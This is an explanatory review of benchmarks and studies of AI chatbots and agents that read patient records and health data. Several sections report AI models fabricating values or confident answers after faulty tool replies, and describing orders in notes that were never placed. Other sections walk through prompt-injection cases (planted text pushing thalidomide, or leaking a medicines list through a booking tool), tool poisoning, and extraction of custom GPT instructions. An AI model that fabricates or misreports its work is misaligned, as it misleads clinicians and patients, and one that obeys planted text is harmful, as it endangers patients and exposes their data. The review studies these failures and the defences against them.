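A retrieval task can fail even when every request succeeds. *FHIR-AgentBench* (Lee, Bach and colleagues, 2025) includes a question about how many times a patient was prescribed famotidine, a drug that reduces stomach acid, during their last hospital visit. The model retrieved the patient's 4 hospital visits and 77 prescriptions, then wrote a short program to search the prescriptions for the drug's name. But each prescription in these records contains only a reference to a separate entry that names the drug, so the program found no match and the model answered zero instead of one.

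### Scores from 2025 and 2026

In the first MedAgentBench tests, the best of 12 models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, completed 69.67 per cent of the tasks. Chen and colleagues later reached 91 per cent with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 by rewriting the instructions and replacing hand-written web requests with ready-made tools. They reached 98 per cent by adding notes on earlier failures. GPT-4.1 is already an old model, so the benchmark probably can't distinguish well between current ones.

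Three benchmarks from 2026 use harder problems. Liu and colleagues adapted real written consultations between primary care doctors and specialists into tasks that need 27 tool calls on average. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and Xue, 2026) tests whether systems can judge if a patient's record supports a clinical conclusion, and lets them answer that the data are missing or ambiguous. *PatientFlowSynth* (Cuturrufo, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) contains several versions of each invented patient's chart, so that the evidence for the same claim can be positive, negative, conflicting or absent.

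| Benchmark | Size | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| MedAgentBench (2025) | 300 tasks | 70 per cent at first, later 98 per cent with GPT-4.1 |
| FHIR-AgentBench (2025) | 2,931 questions | 50 per cent with o4-mini |
| PhysicianBench (May 2026) | 100 tasks | 46 per cent with GPT-5.5 |
| CliniCARE-Bench (August 2026) | 750 cases | 76 per cent for the best of 16 systems |
| PatientFlowSynth (November 2026) | 18,000 tasks | 51 per cent with GPT-5.6 Luna and 80 per cent with GPT-5.6 Terra, both with a hint and on part of the benchmark |

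The newer scores are lower because the tasks are harder and the grading is stricter. A PhysicianBench task has nearly seven checkpoints on average, and a model must pass all of them. GPT-5.5 scored 46 per cent, but it seldom reached a wrong conclusion. It more often failed by leaving out a required detail, such as a dose or a plan for monitoring the patient. PatientFlowSynth counts a correct answer as a failure if the model cites the wrong set of records. Without that rule and the checks on the model's searches, GPT-5.6 Luna would score 73 per cent with the hint.

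GPT-5.5 solved 57 per cent of PhysicianBench tasks at least once in three attempts but only 28 per cent all three times, so it was unreliable on about half of the tasks it could solve. It failed the other 43 per cent every time, compared with the roughly 15 per cent expected if each attempt had an independent 46 per cent chance of success. Chatrath and colleagues also found that systems tended to repeat their own wrong answers. Asking a chatbot the same question twice can therefore reveal some errors, but two matching answers may both be wrong.

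### Where the errors occur

A wrong-patient error is especially hard to notice because every later step can be correct. *Clinical Agents Don't Care*, a 2025 study of six models, had them copy diagnosis codes from ten visits into a patient's record. The researchers replaced one visit's identifying details with another patient's. GPT-4.1 marked that visit's code as unknown in only 17.4 per cent of runs, and it never detected a changed age or a single wrong digit in the record number. This risk is greatest for chatbots that look patients up by name or number. It should be smaller when patients sign in to their own accounts, although a hospital may already have filed someone else's result there.

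Models also search in the wrong place. In the study by Lee and colleagues, one model was asked how many times staff had recorded a patient's ostomy output (waste that leaves the body through a surgical opening). It searched 98 procedures and answered zero, but the record held 68 such measurements, stored as observations. Another model searched for breathing rates under a standard code when the hospital had used a local one, and it reported that there was no such reading that day. Neither search produced an error message. A model also can't assume that an empty result means a failed search, because about 24 per cent of the benchmark's questions have no matching records.

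Models also make mistakes about time. Lee and colleagues found that models confused the current hospital stay with earlier ones, or counted every visit when asked only about inpatient stays. MedAgentBench has an HbA1c task that asks for a new test if the latest result is more than a year old, but doesn't say what to do for a patient who has never had the test. Chen and colleagues' model ordered tests for such patients inconsistently until they added a note telling it to treat a missing result as an old one. Some of the rise from 91 to 98 per cent therefore came from telling the model how the task is graded where the instruction is unclear.

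An entry's status can change its meaning. In FHIR, a prescription request does not show that the patient received the drug, and a result marked "entered in error" is not a negative result. A completed visit has the status "finished", so a search for "completed" visits finds nothing. When Cuturrufo and colleagues added a one-sentence explanation of this to GPT-5.6 Luna's task, the model's strict success rate rose from 40.7 to 51.3 per cent. Strict success requires the right answer and the right supporting records.

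The same one-sentence hint made Luna worse at recognising missing evidence. In charts where the evidence was absent, its share of correct labels fell from 49 to 29 per cent. Without the hint, Luna often failed to find the visit and answered "insufficient evidence", which happened to be right. With the hint, it found the visit, read the records around it, and drew a conclusion they did not support. A developer who looked only at the overall score would have seen an improvement. The hint raised GPT-5.6 Terra's success much more, from 36 to 80 per cent, but made no clear difference to Claude Opus 4.8 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

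Overconfidence of this kind was also common in CliniCARE-Bench. When the record did not justify a firm verdict, the 16 systems gave one anyway in 21 to 55 per cent of cases. In one case, a patient with liver disease arrived confused and with fluid in the abdomen. Nobody had tested the fluid for infection, which doctors need to do in such cases. Thirteen systems still gave a definite verdict on whether the record established the cause of the confusion. Seven ruled out infection because blood cultures, urine cultures and a chest X-ray had found no sign of it, but those tests do not examine the abdominal fluid.

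Some correct verdicts in that benchmark also rested on poor investigations. Scores fell by 5 to 15 percentage points when Chatrath and colleagues stopped crediting verdicts reached through shortcuts that their clinicians had prohibited. More reasoning effort raised accuracy by only 0.7 points. The reference verdicts came from three AI systems, which agreed with clinicians on 91 per cent of the sample cases that had a defined answer, so a few of the apparent errors may be errors in the reference verdicts.

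In PhysicianBench, the most common problem with orders was that the model described the right action in its note but never created the order. A doctor who read only the note could believe that a scan had been ordered. ChatGPT's Epic plugin is read-only, but an Action that can write to an outside system could fail in the same way.

Pass-or-fail scores can hide changes in what a model orders. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran 50 MedAgentBench tasks five times each on two small open models. At a setting that allowed more random variation, Llama-3.1-8B placed an order in at least one run for 43 of the tasks, and its orders differed between runs for all 43. In 26 tasks it ordered something in some runs and nothing in others. In 28 it changed a code, a recorded value, a drug or a dose. The benchmark reported the same failure in every run for 22 of the 43 tasks. Both models are far weaker than the ones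 behind ChatGPT, so these rates don't apply to ChatGPT, but the scoring problem would also affect a strong model.

### Whether tools improve the answers

Comparing the same model with and without retrieval calls is difficult when the data are whole patient records. The average record in FHIR-AgentBench is about 3 million tokens (the word fragments that models process), which is too long to paste into the context window. Lee and colleagues therefore gave every version of their system a way to retrieve records, and compared versions that could write and run code on the retrieved data with versions that could not.

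When OpenAI's o4-mini could search repeatedly but not run code, it answered 20 per cent of questions correctly. With code, it answered 50 per cent. It found slightly fewer of the relevant records in the second case (68 per cent, down from 71), so the gain came from processing the data better. A simpler version of the system, which could search only once, shows that the benefit depended heavily on the question:

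| Records needed for the answer | Correct without code | Correct with code |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital visits | 88 per cent | 55 per cent |
| Procedures | 66 per cent | 53 per cent |
| Observations, such as laboratory results | 2 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Medications | 5 per cent | 10 per cent |
| None, because no record matched | 23 per cent | 55 per cent |

The model is old, and a current one would probably achieve much higher rates. The results still show that an extra tool can improve the average while making some answers worse, as the code tool did here for questions about past hospital visits.

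Other comparisons suggest that the tools and instructions given to a model greatly affect its accuracy. Chen and colleagues' 91 per cent is 21 points above the original best score, but they changed the model as well as the tools, so the gain from the tools alone is unclear. In a further test, Cuturrufo and colleagues kept the models fixed and used the records of 74 real, de-identified patients, edited to create the four kinds of evidence. When they supplied full rules for interpreting each record's status, success rose from about 63 per cent to 97 per cent for Luna and 99 per cent for Terra. The grader used those same rules, so the test measured whether the models could follow them. Even so, the creator of an Action could put similar rules in the schema's descriptions with little effort.

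*Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* reports modest gains from two tool-using systems that consumed more than ten times as many tokens. Accuracy can fall sharply when a system is given many tasks at once. In *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads* (2026), a single agent's accuracy on retrieval, extraction and dosing fell from 73.1 per cent with 5 tasks to 16.6 per cent with 80. When several agents divided the work, accuracy fell less, from 90.6 to 65.3 per cent. A patient asking one question is closer to the 5-task test, while a hospital using a chatbot to review a whole ward's charts could be closer to the 80-task test.

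For glucose data, the nearest evidence in these benchmarks comes from the calculator that Chen and colleagues gave their model for jobs such as averaging blood glucose readings. They report a large improvement on tasks that involve averages. However, their system returned at most 200 records per search, while the grader could use up to 5,000. That limit could matter for a wearable sensor, which may take a reading every five minutes, or 288 a day. Suppose that each reading is a separate record and the search returns the newest ones first:

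```text
newest 200 readings (16 h 40 min):  average 180 mg/dL
oldest  88 readings ( 7 h 20 min):  average  90 mg/dL

24-hour average = (200 × 180 + 88 × 90) ÷ 288 = 152.5 mg/dL
```

The calculator would return 180, which is the correct average of the readings it received but not of all the day's readings. This example is invented, and the benchmark did not use a continuous sensor feed. A creator could avoid the problem by having the service calculate the average itself and return it with the number of readings, though neither step would show whether the sensor was accurate.

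### OpenAI's physician evaluation

The figures that OpenAI published with the Epic plugin on 1 September 2026 look much better than the benchmark scores. Physicians evaluated ChatGPT's responses in 27 uses of patient records, including medication reviews, clinical timelines and patient handover summaries. Across 4,363 ratings, they rated 99.1 per cent of responses safe. In a separate evaluation of five public data sources, they rated more than 93 per cent of responses "good" or better for accuracy on each source.

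The same model could plausibly score 99 per cent for safety and 46 per cent for task success. Physicians rate a response safe if they think it is unlikely to cause harm, though OpenAI does not publish the definition its raters used. A task success rate measures how often the model did everything a task required. If ChatGPT wrongly replied that it could find no recent potassium result, a physician might rate the reply safe, but a benchmark would mark it wrong. PhysicianBench can also fail a sensible note that lacks one required detail.

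The rating also depends on what the physician could see, because a summary that omits a drug allergy may look harmless to someone who reads only the summary. OpenAI's announcement does not state whether the raters checked each response against the full chart, or how often ChatGPT missed a relevant record. It also does not state how many patients were included, whether their charts were real, which model produced the responses, or how often two physicians agreed. If several physicians rated each response, there were fewer than 4,363 responses.

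There is no breakdown by use either. About 39 ratings were not "safe". If all the ratings were divided evenly among the uses, each use would have about 162. If all 39 concerned medication reviews, nearly a quarter of the ratings for that use would then have been unfavourable. The 39 were probably more spread out, but the total can't rule out this extreme case.

The evaluation is still valuable because it tested ChatGPT on the kind of work clinicians would give it. The results suggest physicians seldom saw an obvious danger in the responses. They can't be compared with the benchmarks unless OpenAI publishes how many responses were complete and correct when checked against the chart. OpenAI also reports no comparison with answers given without the connection.

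### What the test records leave out

Many of these benchmarks use records from two American hospital systems. MedAgentBench and PhysicianBench use records from Stanford, while FHIR-AgentBench, CliniCARE-Bench and the wrong-patient study use MIMIC-IV, a research database from a Boston hospital. Other hospitals use different local codes and have different gaps in their records. A consumer who connects records from several providers may also have duplicate prescriptions or conflicting medicine lists.

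PatientFlowSynth uses invented charts, so researchers can change one fact at a time, which is hard to do with real charts. But it divides its tasks equally among the four kinds of evidence, so its scores don't predict how often a model would be wrong in a clinic. Its questions also have a fixed structure, while a worried patient is more likely to ask whether her kidneys are all right than to name a test, a visit and a date.

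Most of the tests don't let the model talk to a patient. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) introduces a benchmark that gives the model tools for interviewing a patient as well as for reading and changing records. Sometimes asking the patient is the only way to find out that they no longer take a drug listed in their record.

The records also usually stay the same unless the model changes them. *A clinical environment simulator for dynamic AI evaluation* proposes a simulated hospital where a patient's illness develops in response to treatment, and beds and staff can run short. An unnecessary scan in such a test could delay another patient's scan, whereas existing tests would at most deduct a point for it.

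FHIR-AgentBench also makes time easier to handle than it is in real use, because it gives the model a time to assume when a question depends on it, for example one minute before midnight on 31 December 2133. A chatbot connected to a glucose sensor has to find the current time itself before it can work out how old a reading is.

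## What happens when an outside source is faulty or hostile

In most of the record tests described so far, the server returned correct data and the model made the errors. A real source may contain text that someone wrote to steer the model. It may also unintentionally return wrong or outdated data, or return nothing. The company that runs it may be dishonest, or may change the service after a user has approved it. Researchers have tested versions of all these cases, but mostly on systems other than health chatbots with Actions.

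### Text written to steer the model

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, JAMA Network Open, 2025) describes 12 simulated patient conversations, each run three times on each of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, with and without injected text. Some of the injected text used the patient's details to promote red ginseng or an opioid, and the rest cited invented studies or guidelines. The models recommended an unsafe or unsuitable treatment in 102 of 108 conversations with injected text, compared with 4 of 108 without it.

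The researchers then tested larger models on one case, a pregnant woman with nausea. The injected text promoted thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug in all five runs, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in four. No model recommended it without the injected text.

In the main experiment, software added this text to the user's message, and in the follow-up, code imitating a compromised browser did the same, so none of it came through a tool. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, which covers health systems, distinguishes this direct injection, through the user's prompt, from indirect injection. Developers train models to give less weight to instructions in a tool's reply than to instructions from a user, so the 94 per cent success rate is not an estimate of how often an attack through an Action would succeed.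 An attacker who controls the browser also doesn't need an Action. But the study does show that a model that accepts false evidence may then recommend something very dangerous.

*MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) tested 13 open models with hostile text in either the user's question or a retrieved document, and used another model to rate the harm in each answer. Qwen-2.5-72B gave severely harmful answers 65.7 per cent of the time when the text was in the question and 7.8 per cent when it was in a document. All 13 models gave fewer severely harmful answers in the document tests, although the rate there ranged from 1.6 to 64.1 per cent. The gap was smaller for answers with at least moderate harm, which made up 77.6 per cent of the same Qwen model's answers in the question tests and 53.1 per cent in the document tests.

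The researchers built the two sets of attacks from different questions, so the two routes can't be compared cleanly. They also counted an answer as unsafe if the rating model's output was unreadable, which probably inflates the rates. Still, the document figures are the better guide to Actions, because an Action's reply is more like a retrieved document than a user's message.

Wu, Wu and Zheng point out that text in an Action's reply can override a custom GPT creator's instructions and influence how the model uses other tools. Suppose a chatbot has one Action for fetching hospital letters and another for booking appointments. Someone with a stolen staff account adds a passage to a letter, telling the chatbot to include the patient's full medicines list in every booking request. If the model complies, the booking company receives the list. A different passage, stating that a cardiologist has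 already ruled out heart trouble, could lead the chatbot to reassure a patient with chest pain. Wu, Wu and Zheng attacked GPTs through the chat, web pages and uploaded files, so their tests do not show how often hostile Action replies would succeed.

The cardiologist passage is hard to detect because it contains no instruction. In *The Model Knows Better*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) added passages of both kinds to 591 medical exam cases. Averaged over eight kinds of attack, Qwen3.8-27B switched from a correct answer to the attacker's chosen answer in 28.7 per cent of cases, and the older Llama-3.3-70B did so in 52.2 per cent. In one case, a false note about a specialist consensus changed the advice for a newborn exposed to HIV from preventive medicine to reassurance.

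Having several models discuss the case did not reliably help, because they all read the same false note. With Llama, one such system did worse than the single model, at 60.9 per cent. The models often had the knowledge to spot the false claim but did not use it while answering. When the researchers asked a model that had followed the injected text to check it separately against the patient's findings, it rejected the text 84 to 89 per cent of the time.

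### Honest sources that return bad data

A source can mislead a chatbot without any attacker. Suppose a glucose sensor reads too low because its wearer is lying on it. The service returns 58 mg/dL with a fresh timestamp, and the chatbot advises her to take sugar she doesn't need. The API call succeeds and the model interprets the reply correctly, so she would need a finger-prick test to find the error.

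Documents can mislead in the same way. eMarketer's *ChatGPT Health shows inconsistent safety safeguards in high-risk medical scenarios* reports a study in which nine models accepted false medical information in 32 per cent of the original prompts. One discharge note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to drink cold milk, and several models failed to flag the advice as unsafe.

Models handle a failed call much better when the reply says plainly that it failed. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for values that it could get only from a tool, such as a patient's latest haemoglobin, and made every reply unusable. They counted an answer as dishonest if it gave a value that the reply could not support, or if it blamed an invented policy or limitation. Their main analysis covered 688 questions, with these results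 under an instruction to answer from the tool's output:

| What the tool returned | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|
| A server error or a timeout | 0 per cent |
| "OK", with no data | 8.1 per cent |
| "OK", with out-of-date or unavailable data | 18.6 per cent |
| "OK", with a garbled value | 23.3 per cent |
| "OK", with the value blacked out | 45.3 per cent |

Medical results were only one of 16 subject areas, but the lesson should still apply to health chatbots. If the glucose service has no recent reading, it should return an explicit error rather than a success message with an empty field.

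Incomplete data is especially risky because the part that arrives looks normal. Suppose a record service returns only the first page of a patient's medicines list, and warfarin, a blood thinner, is on the second. The chatbot might then say that ibuprofen is safe with the patient's other medicines, although taking it with warfarin can cause serious bleeding. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, created faults of this kind in 30 office-style tasks involving files, databases and web services. Across four models, 38.3 per cent of runs with partial data ended in a confident wrong answer. When the system denied access outright, the figure was 15.3 per cent, and the models mostly reported the failure.

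The true rate for partial data was probably higher, because in some of those runs the fault never occurred or changed nothing. When data arrived damaged or partial, the models rarely requested it again. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated least often, in 5.5 per cent of all faulted runs, but did so in 27.2 per cent of those with partial data.

Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment on patient records, reported in *MedToolFault and MedGuard*. They took tasks from MedAgentBench and made the record tools time out, return old values, mix in another patient's results or supply conflicting data. They tested eight small open models, one in two modes. On tasks that a model could complete with working tools, it failed in 32.2 to 67.8 per cent of the faulty runs. Larger commercial models would probably do better.

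A timeout is harder to handle when the call changes the record. If a chatbot requests a repeat prescription and receives no confirmation, the pharmacy may or may not have received the request. Trying again could order the drug twice, while giving up could leave the patient without it. Zhan and colleagues tested 60 cases in which the record system had saved the change but the reply listed the outcome as unknown. Qwen3-8B created 5 duplicates on its own and 51 under an ordinary retry policy.

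A checking tool can also give false reassurance. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a wellness assistant that had to reconcile heart-rate peaks with location and symptom logs. The locations didn't make sense, but the checking tool compared only the times. Gemini 3 Flash accepted the tool's approval and reported that the records were fully aligned. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 told the user that a necessary tool was missing.

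### Dishonest services and tools that change

A dishonest service can use its schema to request more data than it needs, without having to trick the model. Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs*, examined 10,000 custom GPTs, of which 1,568 offered external services. Of these, 738 collected users' queries and 8 collected personal data, such as email addresses, that their functions did not require. Collecting queries is often legitimate, as with a search service, but the same field would give a dishonest symptom checker everything a patient typed, with a plausible reason for having it.

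An outside service can also profit from the answers it returns. A company that supplies glucose readings and sells supplements could attach an invented study recommending its product. In the ginseng conversations in JAMA Network Open, the injected recommendation succeeded all 45 times, which suggests that this could work, although the injected text there too came from the user's side.

Users may not know which service they are dealing with. Before the GPT store opened, Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Opening A Pandora's Box*, identified 26 ways to attack or misuse custom GPTs and confirmed 19 of them at least partly. In one, ChatGPT displayed a trusted domain name while the GPT visited a page the attacker had chosen. OpenAI may have changed this display since, but content on a familiar domain can still be untrustworthy, because many sites host pages written by other people.

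*Securing the AI Agent* (2026) points out that a model reads a tool's description as trusted context, so a hostile description can steer the model before it makes any call. This is usually called tool poisoning. In a "rug pull", a tool turns hostile after users have come to trust it. For example, a sensor company's new owner might edit the description so that the model includes the user's diagnoses in every request for a reading.

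With a custom GPT, the creator stores the schema, so the sensor company can't edit the description. But the company can still change its replies or what it does with the data. Plugins are more exposed because the MCP server supplies the descriptions, and an edited description could reach the model unless the platform freezes the approved version. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) reports tests of four tool-poisoning attacks on seven programs that connect models to MCP servers. The attacks always succeeded against some programs, but others had better protection, so the results do not give a success rate for ChatGPT.

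### What the tested defences achieve

The simplest defence against injected text is to tell the model that the record contains data and may contain no valid instructions. Sakib and colleagues compared this with several alternatives. The figures here are for a system in which models can discuss a case as a team:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, Qwen | Attacks that succeeded, Llama |
|---|---|---|
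| None | 26.8 per cent | 60.9 per cent |
| Warning in the prompt | 18.7 per cent | 61.1 per cent |
| Markers around the record | 27.8 per cent | 62.0 per cent |
| Model trained to ignore instructions in data | Not tested | 54.7 per cent |
| Filter that removes injected text | 15.0 per cent | 23.9 per cent |
| Checking judgments against findings | 3.7 per cent | 7.4 per cent |

Markers and warnings did little to protect Llama, perhaps because most of the attacks used persuasive text rather than instructions. The specially trained model's accuracy on clean medical cases also fell from 81.4 to 61.9 per cent. The PromptArmor filter looks for instructions and flagged none of the persuasive passages in two further benchmarks.

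The most effective method in the table is the researchers' own. It separates observations, such as symptoms and test results, from judgments, such as diagnoses and recommendations. If a judgment supports the system's answer, a model checks the judgments against the observations alone, removes any that fail, and has the system answer again. This costs about $2 per 1,000 records and barely changes accuracy on clean cases, but it can remove correct advice that the checking model doesn't know enough to confirm. On the hardest questions, a true note raised accuracy from 37 to 83 per cent, but only to 52 per cent with the defence on.

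Stronger instructions can also make a model refuse harmless questions. Lee, Jang and Choi told models to prioritise system instructions over retrieved text. This cut Qwen-2.5-72B's severe-harm rate for hostile documents from 7.8 to 1.6 per cent, with almost no extra refusals. For Meditron-70B, a medical model, the rate fell only from 53.1 to 48.4 per cent, while wrongful refusals rose from 16 to 33.3 per cent.

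Limiting permissions works differently, because it restricts what a deceived model can do. Kearns (2026), in *Why Trust Your Agent?*, redesigned an application that writes medical reports. The original gave one model every tool and all the data. The new version divided the work among several models, gave each only the data and tools it needed, and blocked any tool not on its list. Kearns ran the same attacks on both versions with five small commercial models:

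| Attacker's aim | Original | Redesigned |
|---|---|---|
| Make the model use a tool it should not | 28 per cent | 0 per cent |
| Replace the report | 40 per cent | 0 per cent |
| Obtain patient data or hidden instructions | 12.9 per cent | 4.3 per cent |
| Change the diagnosis through a retrieved record | 48 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Change the diagnosis through a clinical text field | 76.7 per cent | 73.3 per cent |

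No patient records leaked from the redesigned version. In six trials the model still tried to make the forbidden call, and the list blocked it. But permissions gave almost no protection against false statements in clinical text fields, because the model needed to read those fields to write the report. These results are exploratory because Kearns grouped the attacks by aim after seeing the outcomes and was the only person to score them.

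The redesign also raised the accuracy of ordinary reports from 72.5 to 86.5 per cent. It made a typical report 5 to 72 seconds slower and raised the cost by at most 20 per cent for four of the five models. It would not have detected a change in an approved tool's behaviour. Kearns suggests fixing or verifying tool definitions, which should catch an edited description but not a service that starts returning false values.

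Restricting a chatbot to approved domains can stop it from sending a medicines list to an unknown server, but an approved sensor company can still return a bad reading or misuse the data it receives. Asking the user to confirm a disclosure could catch a booking request that includes an unnecessary medicines list, if the user reads what the chatbot is about to send. Neither safeguard would correct a false diagnosis in a hospital letter. The experiments described here did not measure the effect of either safeguard separately.

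Faulty replies need other safeguards, and some are very easy to add. Sethi and colleagues added one sentence that required the model to state, before answering, whether retrieval had succeeded. Dishonest answers fell from 14.1 to 0.87 per cent. Ordinary software can read that statement and hold back the answer if retrieval failed. Every reply in the test was unusable, so these figures do not show how often the sentence would make a model reject a good reading. The sentence also cannot help with a faulty reply that looks normal, such as the false 58 from the sensor.

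Kaynar and colleagues used a second, stronger model to monitor the first, together with code that checked whether the values in an answer appeared in the tools' output. Fabrication fell from 17.3 to 10.8 per cent, and correct recovery rose from 45.6 to 56.3 per cent. Monitoring added an average of 6.4 model calls per run. An early version that only asked a model whether an answer was fabricated rejected correct answers almost as often as wrong ones.

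The method that Zhan and colleagues tested, MedGuard, puts the checks in software between the model and the record. It fetches the official entry again, confirms the patient and the status, and looks for a saved change before repeating one. With Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode, correct and safe completion under faults rose from 44.8 to 88.6 per cent. There were no duplicates in the 60 timeout cases. In a follow-up with other models, written instructions to make the same checks were much less effective:

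| Model | No defence | Written instructions | MedGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 53.8 per cent | 51.2 per cent | 71.8 per cent |
| Ministral-3-8B | 49.0 per cent | 59.9 per cent | 79.4 per cent |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 70.0 per cent | 69.4 per cent | 92.2 per cent |

MedGuard made more tool calls, but in this follow-up the models processed fewer tokens. But it also increased the number of Llama-3.1-8B runs with a forbidden change to the record from 125 to 174 out of 202. On another set of tasks, Qwen3.5's successes fell from 481 to 297 out of 732, apparently because MedGuard replaced detailed error messages with a generic one that didn't explain how to fix the request. When a saved change took time to become visible, every model tested with MedGuard failed all 60 cases.

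Kearns proposes, but did not test, another safeguard that would suit the diabetes chatbot. Software could copy important values directly from the service into the answer, so that the model could not alter them, and then check the model's wording against those values. This would catch a model that changed 104 to 140, but not a service that sent 140 instead of 104.

### Newer models and attackers who adapt

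Newer models seem to resist hostile text better, but the evidence is uneven. Willison's report of 720 failed injection attempts concerned a coding tool. In the medical tests by Sakib and colleagues, Qwen3.8-27B resisted better than the older Llama model but still gave the attacker's answer in more than a quarter of cases. These two models differ in much more than age, and neither is among the strongest commercial models of late 2026.

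Those attackers wrote their text once, without seeing the result. The researchers also tested an attacker who could read each answer and revise the text up to five times. On 100 cases with a single Qwen model, the more effective of two such attacks succeeded 84 per cent of the time without a defence and 35 per cent of the time with the check against findings. An attacker who knew how the check worked but could not revise the text succeeded in at most 14 per cent of cases. A defence tested only against fixed attacks may therefore look much safer than it is.

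Someone planting text in a hospital letter usually can't see the patient's conversation, but could test the text on a public GPT with an invented patient. Keeping the GPT's instructions secret would do little to prevent this. Wei and colleagues extracted the instructions from 98.8 per cent of the GPTs they tested, and Wu, Wu and Zheng obtained the details of custom tools in popular GPTs every time they tried. Testing is harder when the reply depends on a real patient's record, which the attacker may never have seen.

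An attacker who can change a test result may not need persuasive text. If the attacker changes a dangerous potassium level of 6.8 to a normal 4.8, the check against findings will treat the false number as evidence. Sakib and colleagues exclude this attack from the scope of their defence because only a check at the source of the data can catch it.

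## Tests and failures of products in use

Researchers ran most of the experiments with bad sources on systems they had built or adapted. Tests of finished products better reflect what patients would encounter, but there are few of them, and the most widely reported one did not use connected data. The most detailed account of a health chatbot with a live connection to a user's own data comes from a journalist who tried it on himself.

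### The Apple Watch test

Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the Washington Post, connected ChatGPT Health to his Apple Health app in January 2026, soon after OpenAI launched it. The app held records of 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements. Fowler asked for simple scores for heart health and longevity, and ChatGPT gave him an F. His column about the test also appeared in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data* (2026).

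His doctor disagreed. Fowler's risk of a heart attack was so low that his insurer probably wouldn't have paid for an extra fitness test to prove the chatbot wrong. Eric Topol, a cardiologist at the Scripps Research Institute, called the assessment "baseless". When Fowler challenged the grade, ChatGPT described it as a rough reading of device data and offered a more useful score if he connected his medical records. The grade rose to a D after he connected them.

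The improvement from F to D may not have come from the records. When Fowler kept asking the same question with everything connected, the grade ranged from F to B, so a rise of one grade is well within the normal variation. He had also reworded the question between the F and the D. Testing whether the records helped would require asking one fixed question many times with the records connected and many times without them.

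Some of ChatGPT's errors came from misinterpreting data that had arrived intact. It relied heavily on VO2 max, the most oxygen a person can use during exercise. Apple Watch only estimates this figure, and measuring it properly takes a treadmill and a mask. Independent researchers have found that the watch's estimates can be too low by an average of 13 per cent. Fowler's resting heart rate also jumped whenever he bought a new watch, which suggests that the device had changed, not his heart. ChatGPT treated both measurements as clear signs of his health.

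The cause of other errors is less clear. ChatGPT had access to Fowler's recent blood tests but sometimes left them out of its analysis, and it lost track of his age, his gender and some recent vital signs between conversations. Fowler could not tell from the answers whether it had failed to retrieve these details or had retrieved them but not used them. In either case, a patient who has connected her records can't assume that a given answer takes them into account.

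OpenAI told Fowler that it could not reproduce the wide swings. The company said ChatGPT might weigh connected sources slightly differently between conversations, and that it was working to make the answers more stable before a wider release. Anthropic's Claude, which also had his Apple Health data, first gave him a C and then varied between C and B−. Its grades varied less than ChatGPT's, but it too was not critical enough of the VO2 max estimate.

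This was one man's data, and there is no medical standard for a letter grade in heart health. A request for a grade is therefore likely to get an arbitrary answer, although ChatGPT could have declined to give one, as it did when Fowler asked at what age he might die. He found the product useful for plotting his data and for narrower questions, such as how his activity had changed after he had children. MedCity News' *WaPo Columnist and CMS Official Provide Dueling Narratives of ChatGPT Health* (2026) compares his account with the very different experience of Amy Gleason, an adviser to the US agency that runs Medicare, whose daughter had also tried the product.

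The version that OpenAI released in July runs on different models from the January version. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches Health in ChatGPT a day after lawsuit seeks to block* (2026) reports that the free version uses GPT-5.5 Instant and paid plans use GPT-5.6 Sol. Fowler's grades therefore apply to the January product, and the swings in the grades may be smaller now.

### The triage study

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT Health could judge how urgently someone needs care (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Nature Medicine, 2026). They ran the main test on 9–11 January, two days after the launch, and connected no outside data. Every message contained the patient's details and told ChatGPT to base its answer only on that message.

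The researchers wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with test results or other measurements and one with only symptoms and history. They varied the patient's race and gender, whether the message included a remark that might sway the answer, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care. This produced 16 variants of each of the 60 cases, for a total of 960 responses. ChatGPT had to choose one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now). Three physicians used clinical guidelines to set the correct answers, and half of the cases had two acceptable answers.

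The headline finding was that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52 per cent of emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the patient needed. The study had 960 responses, but the 52 per cent is 33 of the 64 that came from just two emergency scenarios: an asthma attack that an inhaler had only partly relieved, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood caused by a lack of insulin.

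| Emergency | Under-triaged, with measurements | Under-triaged, symptoms and history only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

The last row comes from an extra test on 27 January, which the researchers added after a reviewer objected to the small number of emergencies. If all the emergencies count equally, the share falls to 33 of 192, or 17 per cent. Both figures depend on which emergencies the researchers picked, so neither is a rate for emergencies in general. The same reviewer adds in the journal's *Peer Review File* that the figure of 960 responses overstates the size of the test, since most of the variations barely changed the answers. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that the emergency sample is small, but argue that the failures were clear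 and potentially harmful, and that real patients would describe their symptoms less completely.

The test did not allow follow-up questions, and OpenAI objected that it did not reflect normal use. A spokesperson told Medical Economics, a trade magazine for doctors, that the product is designed for conversations in which patients answer such questions, not for giving a single recommendation from a single message.

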